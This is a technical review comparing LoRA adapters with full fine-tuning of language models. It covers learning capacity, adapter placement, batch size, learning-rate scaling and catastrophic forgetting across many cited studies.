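An adapter works better in some parts of a model than in others, so its placement matters as well as its number of parameters. Each layer of a language model has attention matrices, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) matrices, which process each position separately. Hu and colleagues originally adapted only attention matrices, and many later researchers did the same.

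Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA performs much worse when applied only to the attention layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only adapters at rank 256 did worse than MLP-only adapters at rank 128, although both had about a quarter of a billion parameters. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters did not improve results further. Biderman and colleagues had found much the same on their programming questions, at ranks 16, 64 and 256.

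Part of the reason is that adapters on attention matrices store less information per parameter than adapters on MLP matrices. When Tan and colleagues compared the two with nearly equal numbers of parameters, the MLP adapters stored 3.06 bits per parameter and the attention adapters stored 2.03. The difference was larger on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where MLP adapters stored 2.27 bits and attention adapters 0.53. However, attention adapters on that model were sensitive to the learning rate, so a better learning rate might narrow the gap.

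Storage can't be the whole reason, because Thinking Machines Lab found that attention-only adapters also did worse on a small dataset that they had plenty of room to store. Its researchers suggest an explanation based on gradients. When a model takes a small step to improve its prediction of one token, the effect on its prediction of another token depends on the dot product of the two gradients. The dot product is a sum over all the weights, so the layers with the most weights, which in these models are the MLP layers, usually contribute the most. An adapter on all layers roughly preserves these sums and so learns much as full fine-tuning does, while an attention-only adapter leaves out the MLP layers' contribution.

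Some early evidence that LoRA learns less may therefore apply only when LoRA is limited to the attention matrices. This objection doesn't apply to the main results of Biderman and colleagues, who adapted every matrix in the model's layers.

### Large batches

LoRA can have a higher loss than full fine-tuning at large batch sizes, even when its rank is high. When Thinking Machines Lab trained on 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's loss rose faster than full fine-tuning's as the batch size increased. The gap was small at a batch size of 32 and shrank during training, but at large batch sizes it persisted and was about the same at every rank.

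The researchers think LoRA does worse with large batches because it trains a product of two matrices, so a step that would be right for the full matrix may translate poorly into steps for the two factors. They have not shown this. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so someone who can choose the batch size can mostly avoid this problem.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, qualify the advice to use small batches. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on 100,000 mathematics examples and tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size. Batch size alone could change accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, but the smallest batch was not always best. The best size grew with the amount of training data and hardly changed between ranks 32 and 256. They kept the number of examples fixed, so larger batches also meant fewer steps, which accounts for some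 of the effect. They did not run full fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether large batches reduce accuracy more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

Batch size also affects comparisons among the many proposed improvements on LoRA. One of these, PiSSA, starts the adapter from the strongest singular vectors of the pretrained matrix, and another, MiLoRA, starts it from the weakest. Lee and Lee found that PiSSA did better than MiLoRA with large batches and worse with small ones, and that ordinary LoRA at its own best batch size beat both. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA and several variants stayed within 1.67 percentage points of one another in mathematics and 2.15 in code at every rank tested. These results give little sign that a better adapter design would close a large gap with full fine-tuning.

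Biderman and colleagues used batches of 192 to 768 sequences, so batch size could have limited LoRA in their experiments too. But they used their largest batches for supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, where LoRA almost matched full fine-tuning.

### Why LoRA needs a higher learning rate

A fair comparison requires a higher learning rate for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. With a single training example, one step of Adam moves every trained parameter by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient. In full fine-tuning, each output of a layer depends on n weights, one for each input. All n weights move in the direction that reduces the loss, and for inputs of ordinary size, together they change the output by about ηn.

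At the first LoRA step, only the changes to B affect the output, because B starts at zero. B receives the input as r numbers, where r is the rank, so at learning rate η its changes have a combined effect of about ηr. LoRA multiplies this by α/r, which gives ηα. In full fine-tuning, the changes act on all n inputs to the layer, so their combined effect is about ηn. With n = 4096 and α = 32, the first LoRA step changes the output about 128 times less than a full fine-tuning step with the same learning rate.

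Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 10 times that for full fine-tuning across 14 Llama and Qwen models. A rate 128 times higher would fully make up for LoRA's slow start, but it would soon be too high because LoRA speeds up as B grows. The lab's preliminary evidence for runs of under about 100 steps points to a ratio of 15, as one would expect if LoRA has less time to speed up. The researchers say they have no adequate theory of why the ratio is about 10. Their simple argument gives n/2α, or 64 for the values above.

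O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning (about 0.001 versus 0.00003) on models from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. This differs less from the estimate of 10 than it seems to, because they tried learning rates about three times apart, which makes 10 and 33 neighboring values on their grid. Loss also changed little near the best rate, and their fitted ratio was too uncertain for them to rely on. Most of their runs lasted only a few hundred steps, which may also favor a higher ratio.

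*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) supplies part of the missing theory. It derives how the learning rate η should change with the width n and the rank r so that the change each step makes to a layer's output neither vanishes nor explodes as the matrices grow. For full fine-tuning, η should shrink in proportion to 1/n. For LoRA with the usual starting values and the α/r factor, η should shrink only in proportion to 1/√n and should not depend on the rank.

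Chen and colleagues also analyze a version of LoRA that starts with random values in B and zeros in A, and multiplies BA by 1 instead of α/r. In this version the best learning rate scales as 1/n, just as in full fine-tuning. In their tests, its best rate closely matched that of full fine-tuning on most models, except RoBERTa-large. A low-rank adapter can therefore use the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, and the usual ratio of 10 or more between their best rates comes from how people set up LoRA rather than from low rank itself.

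The theory covers only one trained layer, a single example and a simplified form of Adam, and it strictly applies only as the width and rank grow without bound. It implies that the ratio between the two learning rates should increase with the square root of the width, but Thinking Machines Lab found no dependence on width.

Its prediction about rank has held up better, and is relevant to the results of Biderman and colleagues. Their choice of α gave every rank the same multiplier. Under the theory, the best learning rate then falls as 1/√r, so the best rate at rank 16 should be four times the best rate at rank 256. They lowered the rate for rank 256 in supervised fine-tuning because training had become unstable, but they list one LoRA rate for all ranks in continued pretraining. If that rate was too low for rank 256, it was even further below the best rate for rank 16, which may explain some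 of the difference between ranks in their table.

### How large the gap is after tuning

O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten ran the broadest tuned comparison. They trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models for one pass on 5,000 examples from each of four Baseten customer datasets (security, leasing, support and docs). They applied LoRA at rank 64 to all layers. They matched LoRA and full fine-tuning runs by model, dataset and batch size, and compared each method at its best learning rate, which gave 72 comparisons.

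Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss than LoRA in all 72 comparisons. The comparisons share models and data, so they are not independent tests, but chance is an unlikely explanation for such a uniform result. The differences were very small. LoRA recovered a median of 98% of the improvement that full fine-tuning made over the pretrained model. At fixed default settings, the average gap in loss shrank from 0.008 nats per token on the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.003 on the 32-billion-weight model.

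A lack of adapter capacity doesn't explain the remaining gap. The leasing dataset has about a million answer tokens, and a rank-8 adapter on Qwen3-4B has more than 20 million parameters, around 40 times the capacity needed according to the estimate. Even so, on the two datasets where O'Neill and colleagues varied the rank, the loss was 0.006 to 0.010 nats higher at rank 8 than at rank 64, while going from 64 to 128 changed it by less than 0.001. They kept α at 32 and the learning rate at 0.001 throughout, which should be roughly fair to all ranks if the theory of Chen and colleagues is right. A low rank therefore seems to raise the loss slightly well before an adapter reaches its capacity.

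Users probably wouldn't notice LoRA's slightly higher loss. O'Neill and colleagues also had a language model score the outputs against each customer's criteria. With the same model, task and number of training passes, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning, scoring clearly higher on leasing and about the same on support. These scores are not an independent check, because Baseten had built the datasets by revising outputs until they passed the same evaluation. But they do show that a slightly lower loss doesn't necessarily produce better outputs, even on the task the data was designed for.

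Older comparisons on smaller models found gaps that a user might notice. Alderete and colleagues cite one in which LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning across more than 100 tasks on T5-base, an early Google model with about 220 million weights. Another, which repeated each run with 10 to 20 random seeds, found LoRA 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points behind on tasks with over 1,000 examples. If the gap shrinks as models get larger, as O'Neill and colleagues found, these figures probably overstate it for current models.

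### When LoRA learns less

The two sides of this dispute agree about most cases. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that LoRA does worse on very large datasets, and its *LoRA Primer*, a guide for customers, repeats the warning. Biderman and colleagues recommend LoRA for supervised fine-tuning and advise against it for continued pretraining. Someone teaching a model a new domain from billions of tokens should expect LoRA to learn more slowly than full fine-tuning and reach a lower final performance, even at rank 256. For supervised datasets of up to a few tens of millions of tokens, the gap is negligible for most purposes if LoRA has adapters on all layers, a rank of about 64, a moderate batch size and a learning rate chosen for LoRA. The learning rate used for full fine-tuning would be 10 to 33 times too low, which could easily produce a larger gap than low rank does.

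There is little evidence between these sizes. The programming questions, at 73 million tokens, needed rank 256, although the capacity estimate suggested that rank 16 would be enough. The size of the gap in continued pretraining is also uncertain, because the main evidence comes from single runs on one 2023 model, with learning rates that probably did not suit every rank. Repeating the runs with a separate learning-rate search at each rank would probably narrow the gap. Closing it entirely would be surprising, given how far rank 256 fell behind in mathematics and how much more data there was than an adapter of that size could store.

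## Whether LoRA forgets less

Biderman and colleagues also measured how much of its original ability each Llama-2-7B model had kept, using the average score on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. A rank-16 adapter that had barely begun training on raw code averaged 0.645, and guessing would give about 0.33. After the longest training of each kind, the averages were:

| Training | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
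|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code, 20 billion tokens | 0.635 | 0.626 | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| Programming questions, 16 passes | 0.609 | 0.509 | 0.517 | 0.414 |
| Mathematical web pages, 20 billion tokens | 0.637 | 0.627 | 0.616 | 0.618 |
| Mathematics questions, 16 passes | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.567 | 0.559 |

The model forgot much more after full fine-tuning on code than after LoRA at any rank. Training on the programming questions caused the most forgetting. Full fine-tuning on them removed about three quarters of the model's margin over guessing, and LoRA at rank 64 removed a little less than half.

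In mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 forgot about as much as full fine-tuning. For the web pages, Biderman and colleagues compare LoRA's score of 0.616 after 20 billion tokens with full fine-tuning's score of 0.613 after 16 billion. Full fine-tuning had recovered to 0.618 by 20 billion tokens, so it isn't clear which method forgot less. Lower ranks forgot less, but on the web pages they also learned almost nothing.

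The difference between the two domains probably comes mostly from the data, since the mathematical web pages contain a lot of ordinary English. Full fine-tuning used the same learning rate on the web pages and the raw code, but LoRA's rate was four times lower on the code. A lower rate usually causes less forgetting, so this may have widened the gap between the methods on code.

### Trade-offs between learning and forgetting

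A model that changes less will forget less, as Biderman and colleagues point out themselves. They therefore also asked whether LoRA forgets less for a given amount of learning, and plotted each model's target score against its average on the three older benchmarks. Their results include several pairs of models that had learned similar amounts. LoRA has rank 256 in each pair:

| Training | LoRA: target score | LoRA: older benchmarks | Full: target score | Full: older benchmarks |
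|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code (LoRA 20 billion tokens, full 4 billion) | 0.224 | 0.617 | 0.218 | 0.599 |
| Programming questions (LoRA 4 passes, full 8) | 0.498 | 0.631 | 0.497 | 0.446 |
| Mathematical web pages (LoRA 16 billion tokens, full 4 billion) | 0.203 | 0.620 | 0.224 | 0.629 |
| Mathematics questions (LoRA 4 passes, full 2) | 0.625 | 0.599 | 0.641 | 0.599 |

On raw code, the gap in forgetting shrinks from 0.072 at equal training length to 0.018 at nearly equal learning, so about three quarters of the original gap is associated with full fine-tuning's extra learning. On the programming questions, the gap is much larger, at 0.185. After a single pass through these questions, the score for full fine-tuning had already fallen to 0.595, while the score for LoRA at rank 256 was still 0.655.

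In mathematics, full fine-tuning learned more than LoRA in both pairs and forgot no more. After training on the full 20 billion tokens of web pages, it was much further ahead on GSM8K, and the two methods forgot the same amount.

Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning the better one for mathematics, but that the patterns vary too much between datasets to say whether the two methods differ fundamentally. The title of their paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, fits their results on raw code best. On the programming questions, LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning, and on the mathematical web pages it learned less without forgetting less. They also varied only the training length to produce their curves. Liu and colleagues reproduced the "forgets less" result when they used the single best learning rate for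 each method, but found the reverse when they varied the learning rate.

Training length also matters on ordinary instruction data. When Biderman and colleagues trained on the broad Tülu-v2-mix collection, full fine-tuning averaged 0.660 on the older benchmarks after two passes, slightly above LoRA's 0.649 to 0.653. After six passes, full fine-tuning had dropped to 0.621, while LoRA ranged from 0.629 at rank 256 to 0.657 at rank 16. But full fine-tuning gained little from the extra passes, and its GSM8K score fell from 0.324 to 0.303, so stopping after two passes would have avoided the forgetting without LoRA.

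### Weight decay, dropout and the variety of outputs

To see how strongly LoRA constrains training, Biderman and colleagues used the programming questions to compare it with two standard techniques for reducing overfitting, each tried at two strengths. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step, and attention dropout randomly ignores some of the links between tokens during training. Full fine-tuning learned and forgot about as much with these techniques as without them, except that models with weight decay got worse overall during long runs. LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as any of the fully fine-tuned models and forgot less.

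The result suggests that preventing overfitting is not enough to prevent forgetting. It is weaker evidence on whether LoRA is especially good at preventing forgetting, because neither of the techniques LoRA was compared with keeps a model near its starting point. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, away from the pretrained values that the model's existing abilities depend on. A fairer comparison would use a technique that pulls the weights back toward those values.

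*A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) compares LoRA with a new method for limiting forgetting and with two penalties on changing the weights. Every LoRA configuration forgot at least 5.7 times as much as the new method. A simple penalty on the distance from the starting weights forgot as little as one version of the new method, though it learned 0.049 nats less. The other penalty, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes most in the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. As its strength increased, measured forgetting fell from 0.27 to 0.094, compared with 0.256 for LoRA at rank 32 and 0.284 at rank 128. Some LoRA configurations learned slightly more than the new method, but the penalties can limit forgetting more than a low rank does.

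*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that adding a penalty to LoRA improved its trade-off between learning and forgetting on Llama-3.1-8B, so some of the forgetting with LoRA alone was avoidable.

Biderman and colleagues also found that LoRA kept the model's outputs more varied than full fine-tuning did. They generated 50 solutions to each HumanEval problem and counted the distinct ones. The original model produced the most, LoRA fewer, and full fine-tuning the fewest, among both the solutions that worked and those that failed. This suggests that LoRA causes less drift in the outputs, even on the target task. Biderman and colleagues cite a similar finding from instruction tuning, in which LoRA shifted the next-token probabilities less than full fine-tuning did and concentrated the shift in places such as sentence openings.

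Counting distinct solutions is a crude measure, since two programs that differ only in a variable name count as different. The added variety also did not help LoRA solve more problems. If a model's solutions differ in useful ways, generating many of them should raise the chance that at least one works. Biderman and colleagues tested this with up to 256 attempts per problem. Full fine-tuning solved more problems than LoRA at rank 256 when given fewer than 64 attempts, and beyond that the two were about equal. LoRA's outputs stayed closer to the original model's, but there is no sign that this made them better.

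### Comparing models with equal accuracy

LoRA might forget less only because it learns less. The rank-16 adapter trained on mathematical web pages, for example, forgot almost nothing but also learned almost nothing. Shuttleworth and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing LoRA and fully fine-tuned models that had reached the same accuracy.

Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, on six classification tasks: judging sentiment, entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), duplicate questions, factual claims and two kinds of common sense. They used LoRA ranks from 1 to 64. On entailment, full fine-tuning scored 87.5% and LoRA between 86.8% and 87.4%. RoBERTa predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, so it has no ordinary next-token loss. To measure forgetting, they hid the words in a sample of its pretraining text one at a time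 and measured the model's loss in predicting them. On all six tasks, this loss was higher after full fine-tuning than after LoRA.

They report the same pattern for Llama-2-7B, but they used models that Biderman and colleagues had trained, so this is not an independent replication. Those models were also not all equally accurate. The best-matched Llama models are still the pair trained on programming questions.

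These results refute the simplest version of the objection by showing that LoRA can forget less than full fine-tuning even when it has learned just as much, at least as measured by accuracy. Shuttleworth and colleagues also call the difference a characteristic of LoRA itself. Their experiment does not establish this, because models with the same accuracy can differ in other ways that affect forgetting.

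Two models with equal accuracy may have gone past the useful part of training by different amounts. Suppose two classifiers both label an example correctly, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.999. Their accuracy is the same, but their losses are 0.105 and 0.001 nats. The second model may have needed many more steps to become so confident, and each step could have moved it further from its starting point. Something like this happened in a separate set of LoRA runs on the entailment task, where the loss on pretraining text kept rising after test accuracy had stopped improving.

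Forgetting also depends on the training settings. In the same runs, LoRA with a high learning rate forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model. With α fixed at 8 instead of twice the rank, LoRA reached similar accuracy but forgot much more. Forgetting probably also varies at a given accuracy in full fine-tuning, but the runs used only one learning rate for it, 0.00001. A lower learning rate might have given the same accuracy with less forgetting.

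At rank 64, LoRA was less accurate than full fine-tuning on the two common-sense tasks, scoring 62.1% against 65.8% on WinoGrande and 61.7% against 65.0% on a test of social situations. Shuttleworth and colleagues had made LoRA's learning rate inversely proportional to its rank, so it fell from 0.0012 at rank 1 to about 0.00002 at rank 64. Under the theory of Chen, Villar and Hayou, it should fall only eightfold at this choice of α, so the rank-64 models may have had too little training. Their low forgetting on these two tasks therefore doesn't help answer the objection.

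### Comparisons since 2025

More recent comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning mostly use small models or narrow tasks, and they disagree about whether LoRA forgets less.

LoRA's largest advantage is in image classification. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained CLIP to classify satellite photographs and then tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday objects and animals. Full fine-tuning reached 97.2% accuracy on the satellite photographs and kept 41.2% of the model's original accuracy on CIFAR-100. LoRA reached 95.2% and kept 86.4%. Even at the learning rate that preserved the most, full fine-tuning kept only 55.0%. LoRA also kept far more after training on pet breeds and on textures, and its accuracy on those tasks was within two points of full fine-tuning's. On traffic signs, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning, reaching 80.8% accuracy.

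LoRA's advantage was smaller in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, in which researchers at Meta and Berkeley taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights. The model's score on a different set of factual questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA. It fell by 11% with the researchers' own method, which updates only a few entries in a large memory built into the model. That model has a different architecture, so the training method may not explain all of the improvement.

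Two other comparisons found no clear advantage for LoRA. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that LoRA, with adapters on all the attention and linear layers, caused about as much forgetting as full fine-tuning in models trained to translate. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer questions and counted the answers it gained and lost. On medical exam questions, full fine-tuning gained 191 and lost 264, while LoRA gained 193 and lost 286. On general-knowledge questions, both methods gained 168, while full fine-tuning lost 188 and LoRA lost 176.

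The Qwen experiment is hard to interpret. It used plain gradient steps instead of Adam, put adapters only on the attention layers, and gave both methods the same learning rate. LoRA would normally learn much less under those conditions, so it is surprising that the two methods gained almost the same number of answers. Still, the result goes against the idea that a low-rank update always protects old knowledge.

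The translation researchers suggest that LoRA helps only when the new task is far from what the model can already do. Their models could translate before fine-tuning, so they needed only a small change, whereas learning to program takes a larger one. This would fit the contrast between code and mathematics on Llama-2-7B. It fits the CLIP results less well, because LoRA also preserved far more of the model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning did there, even though pet photographs are hardly new to a model trained on captioned images.

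A model that forgets less can still be less accurate overall. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained BERT, another small language model, on a series of tasks. The fully fine-tuned model forgot more than the LoRA model but finished with a higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%.

### LoRA compared with other adapters

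The most careful recent measurements of forgetting compare LoRA with other adapter methods but not with full fine-tuning. In October 2026 Li, Lu and Liu tested six methods by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples of mathematics or code, and by training an image generator to draw a particular cat. The methods were LoRA; PiSSA; MiLoRA; orthogonal fine-tuning; DoRA, which trains the length of each row of a weight matrix separately from its direction; and HRA, which changes a matrix through a chain of reflections. Li, Lu and Liu gave the methods roughly equal numbers of trainable parameters, chose a learning rate for each by its score on the new task, and trained every model three times.

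LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of the 12 settings: four of the six in mathematics, both in coding, and three of the four for the image generator. No other method had the lowest in more than one setting. For the language models, forgetting meant the rise in loss on Wikipedia text. For the image generator, it meant how much its pictures changed for unrelated prompts.

An earlier benchmark, *PEFT-Arena* (2026), compared adapters in mathematics and medicine and found that orthogonal fine-tuning often had one of the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and general ability. But as Li, Lu and Liu point out, the benchmark used one learning rate for all methods and trained each configuration only once. When they chose a rate for each method and used repeated runs, they found no consistent advantage for orthogonal methods.

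Some of LoRA's advantage over other adapters in limiting forgetting may again be linked to learning less. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests, the Llama model scored 37.0% with LoRA and 40.5% with PiSSA, while its loss on Wikipedia text rose four times as much with PiSSA. But LoRA scored slightly higher on a second programming benchmark.

Mathematics gives a cleaner comparison. With 39 million trained parameters each, LoRA brought Llama to 71.7% on GSM8K and PiSSA to 70.0%, but the loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.037 nats per token with LoRA and by 0.152 with PiSSA. PiSSA forgot four times as much without learning more, even though its learning rate was only a third of LoRA's. Higher rank doesn't explain the difference. PiSSA starts from a nonzero adapter, so its total change to a matrix can have up to twice the rank of LoRA's, but LoRA at double the rank raised the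 loss by only 0.049. Low rank alone therefore cannot protect a model from forgetting.

LoRA's worst result came from the smallest adapters on Qwen, at rank 7, where it forgot more than any of the other five methods. The selection procedure chose a learning rate of 0.001 at rank 7 and 0.00001 at rank 14. The two LoRA models scored about the same on the GSM8K test (83.1% and 83.2%), but the loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.024 nats per token at rank 7 and by only 0.002 at rank 14.

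## Whether low rank or the learning rate explains the difference

The two Qwen models that Li, Lu and Liu trained at ranks 7 and 14 learned about equally well, but the one with the lower rank and the much higher learning rate forgot far more. This is awkward for the usual explanation of why LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, which runs as follows:

1. Models trained with LoRA forget less than fully fine-tuned models.
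2. The relevant difference between them is the rank of the update.
3. Therefore, a low rank protects old abilities.

LoRA forgets less in many comparisons, most clearly on code. But this shows that low rank is the cause only if nothing else that affects forgetting differs between the models, and usually something does. Forgetting also depends on the learning rate. Researchers tend to try several rates for each method and keep the one that scores best on the new task, without considering how much the model forgets. If the chosen rate is relatively high for full fine-tuning and relatively low for LoRA, full fine-tuning will forget more for a reason unrelated to rank. The two rates can't be compared directly, since LoRA normally needs a rate at least ten times higher to learn equally well.

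### Similar scores, different forgetting

The choice of settings can matter a great deal within full fine-tuning alone. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to pick the right software tool for a request and fill in its inputs. They compared a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16 examples with a rate of 0.00005 and batches of 64. These are average scores over three runs:

| Test | Before training | Lower rate | Higher rate |
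|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (new task) | 41.2 | 66.3 | 67.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.3 | 69.9 | 40.1 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 64.0 | 61.2 | 47.4 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 47.9 | 45.7 | 36.1 |
| HellaSwag | 62.0 | 61.1 | 58.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 71.8 | 71.6 | 70.5 |
| WinoGrande | 71.0 | 71.8 | 73.3 |

The higher learning rate scored 1.03 points more on tool use. That is one question on a 97-question test, and scores varied by about that much between runs. Anyone tuning for that score alone would choose the higher rate, even though the lower rate kept 9.27 points more on average across the six older tests.

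The two settings also differ in batch size, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gap. But in a wider search, higher learning rates increased forgetting on all three new tasks, while smaller batches did not increase it when the learning rate was low.

About three quarters of the points lost at the higher learning rate came from IFEval and HumanEval, where the model has to write its answers. Scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two of the three benchmarks that Biderman and colleagues used, fell by an average of only 0.7 points.

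A model sometimes learns more and forgets less with a milder setting. When Joshi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU questions, the model gained 9.3 points on MMLU with the harsher setting and lost an average of 33.0 across five other tests. With the milder one, it gained 12.1 points and lost nothing. But on questions from the American bar exam, no setting for full fine-tuning produced a large gain with little loss. With the best-balanced setting, the model gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere. With settings that kept the loss to 3 points or less, it gained at most 7.3.

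Joshi and colleagues showed that a fully fine-tuned model chosen for its new-task score may have forgotten much more than it needed to. They did not test LoRA, but compared with such a model, LoRA could appear to protect against forgetting even if its low rank had no effect.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern a year earlier in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*. They trained several open models to do medical calculations from patient notes and to judge how well products match a shopper's search. In most cases, models trained at a learning rate of 0.000001 did about as well on these tasks as models trained at much higher rates, and they kept more of their ability in mathematics, coding and instruction following. But some models still lost general ability at the low rate, and some learned noticeably less.

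Lin and colleagues also derive an upper limit on forgetting for a given amount of learning. In simplified form it is

forgetting ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ,

where Δ is the improvement on the new task, λ is the size of each training step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps lower the limit, but never below k₁Δ. Suppose k₁Δ is 0.02 nats and k₂Δ² is 0.1. Cutting λ from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the limit from 0.07 to 0.03, but cutting it again to 0.01 only brings it to 0.021. An upper limit can fall without the actual forgetting doing so, which makes experiments the better guide here.

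In experiments, lowering the learning rate has the same diminishing return. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained tiny models of 6 million weights on English and then trained them on Spanish until they all reached the same loss. Lower learning rates caused less forgetting of English, but below a certain rate, a tenfold reduction took ten times as many steps to reach the same result.

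### Why larger steps forget more

A model trained at a lower learning rate could forget less because it has learned less. To account for this, Rofin and colleagues compared models at the same loss on the fine-tuning data. They trained four models of about a billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on conversations with an assistant, using a range of learning rates, and tested them on six general tasks during training. At any given fine-tuning loss, models trained at higher learning rates scored lower on the general tasks.

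They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the models' internal states. Using the same texts before and after fine-tuning, they found the main directions in which the states vary and took the average angle between the two sets of directions. At equal loss, the angle was larger for higher learning rates.

Their explanation comes from single training steps. When they lengthened a step, the angle of rotation grew roughly in proportion, but the drop in loss grew more slowly. Training with longer steps therefore reaches a given loss sooner but rotates the states more in total. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 0.010 and rotates the states by 0.001 radians, and a step twice as long lowers the loss by 0.016 and rotates them by 0.002. Lowering the loss by 0.16 then takes sixteen small steps, with a total rotation of 0.016, or ten large ones, with a total rotation of 0.020.

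Whether a step is too large depends on the pretrained model. If the loss curves sharply around the current weights, even a modest step can overshoot. Rofin and colleagues estimated this sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Sharpness rose over pretraining, especially when developers lowered the learning rate toward the end, as they usually do. In SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at that same point in pretraining. A learning rate that was mild for an older model may therefore be harsh for a newer one that was pretrained for longer or on a different schedule.

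Rofin and colleagues matched the models on training loss, but models with the same training loss can perform differently on new examples, so the matched models may not have learned the same amount. The study also included no LoRA models. Still, the result supports the suspicion that Shuttleworth and colleagues could have reduced forgetting in full fine-tuning, without losing accuracy, by lowering the learning rate.

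### Comparing the methods over many learning rates

Liu and colleagues tested this most directly, with frontiers that cover a range of learning rates for both methods. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on mathematics, general instructions and code, and used LoRA at ranks 4, 8, 32 and 128.

When Liu and colleagues compared the checkpoints at which each method had learned the most, LoRA generally forgot less, as Biderman and colleagues had found. But LoRA's whole frontier was worse, because for every LoRA checkpoint, some full fine-tuning checkpoint had learned at least as much and forgotten less. In mathematics, the only task for which Liu and colleagues list LoRA's learning rates, they tried five rates at each LoRA rank and four for full fine-tuning, so a larger number of full fine-tuning runs doesn't explain the result.

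Liu and colleagues found that the trade-off between learning and forgetting generally improved as the rank went up. This result is even harder to reconcile with the idea that low rank protects a model, because the lowest ranks should then have had the best trade-off.

Liu and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B on MetaMathQA, a large set of mathematics problems, following the set-up of Biderman and colleagues. When each method used the learning rate at which it learned the most, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. At lower rates, full fine-tuning tended to learn more and forget less than LoRA. Liu and colleagues conclude that their findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because Biderman and colleagues compared the methods at only one learning rate each, and full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less at a lower rate.

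A difference in learning rate can look like an effect of rank. When each model was trained at its best learning rate, LoRA at rank 64 forgot more than LoRA at rank 256, mainly because training at rank 256 failed at the highest rate, 0.0005, so its best rate was lower. Someone who saw only the final scores might have concluded that higher ranks forget less.

The Llama experiment covers only mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning preferable. LoRA's clearest advantage was on the programming questions, and the only model Liu and colleagues trained on code was GPT-2. Lower learning rates for full fine-tuning might shrink or eliminate the gap on programming questions in a seven-billion-weight model, but these experiments can't show that they would.

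### A formula for forgetting

Liu and colleagues offer an explanation based on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into training steps. Most developers pretrain with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Muon, a newer optimizer, makes each step about equally strong in all directions of a weight matrix. Liu and colleagues pretrained one GPT-2 model with each optimizer, then fully fine-tuned both models with each. On all three tasks, each model had the better trade-off when they fine-tuned it with the same optimizer they had used to pretrain it.

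To explain this, they approximate the forgetting caused by a small change to the weights. The loss on pretraining text after a change Δ is roughly

old loss + g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ,

where g is the gradient of the pretraining loss and H describes how the loss curves in each direction. By the end of pretraining the gradient is close to zero, so the middle term nearly vanishes and the curvature term remains. After some further approximations, the forgetting due to one layer is proportional to

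½ E‖ΔWx‖².

Here x is the layer's input when the model reads pretraining text, ‖ΔWx‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the layer's output, and E is the average over such texts. So an update causes forgetting to the extent that it changes the layer's output on pretraining text.

The rank of ΔW doesn't appear in the formula. For a rank-one update with singular value 2 and input direction v, the formula gives ½ × 2² × 4 = 8 if the squared component of old inputs along v averages 4, but only 0.02 if it averages 0.01. So two updates with the same norm and the lowest possible rank can differ by a factor of 400 in how harmful they are.

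The size of the update affects forgetting more than learning. Liu and colleagues assume that the loss on the new task falls in proportion to the size of the update. If forgetting grows with the square of that size, an update half as large would bring half the learning but only a quarter of the forgetting. This fits the finding that a model trained somewhat more mildly often learns nearly as much and forgets much less, although both approximations break down for large updates.

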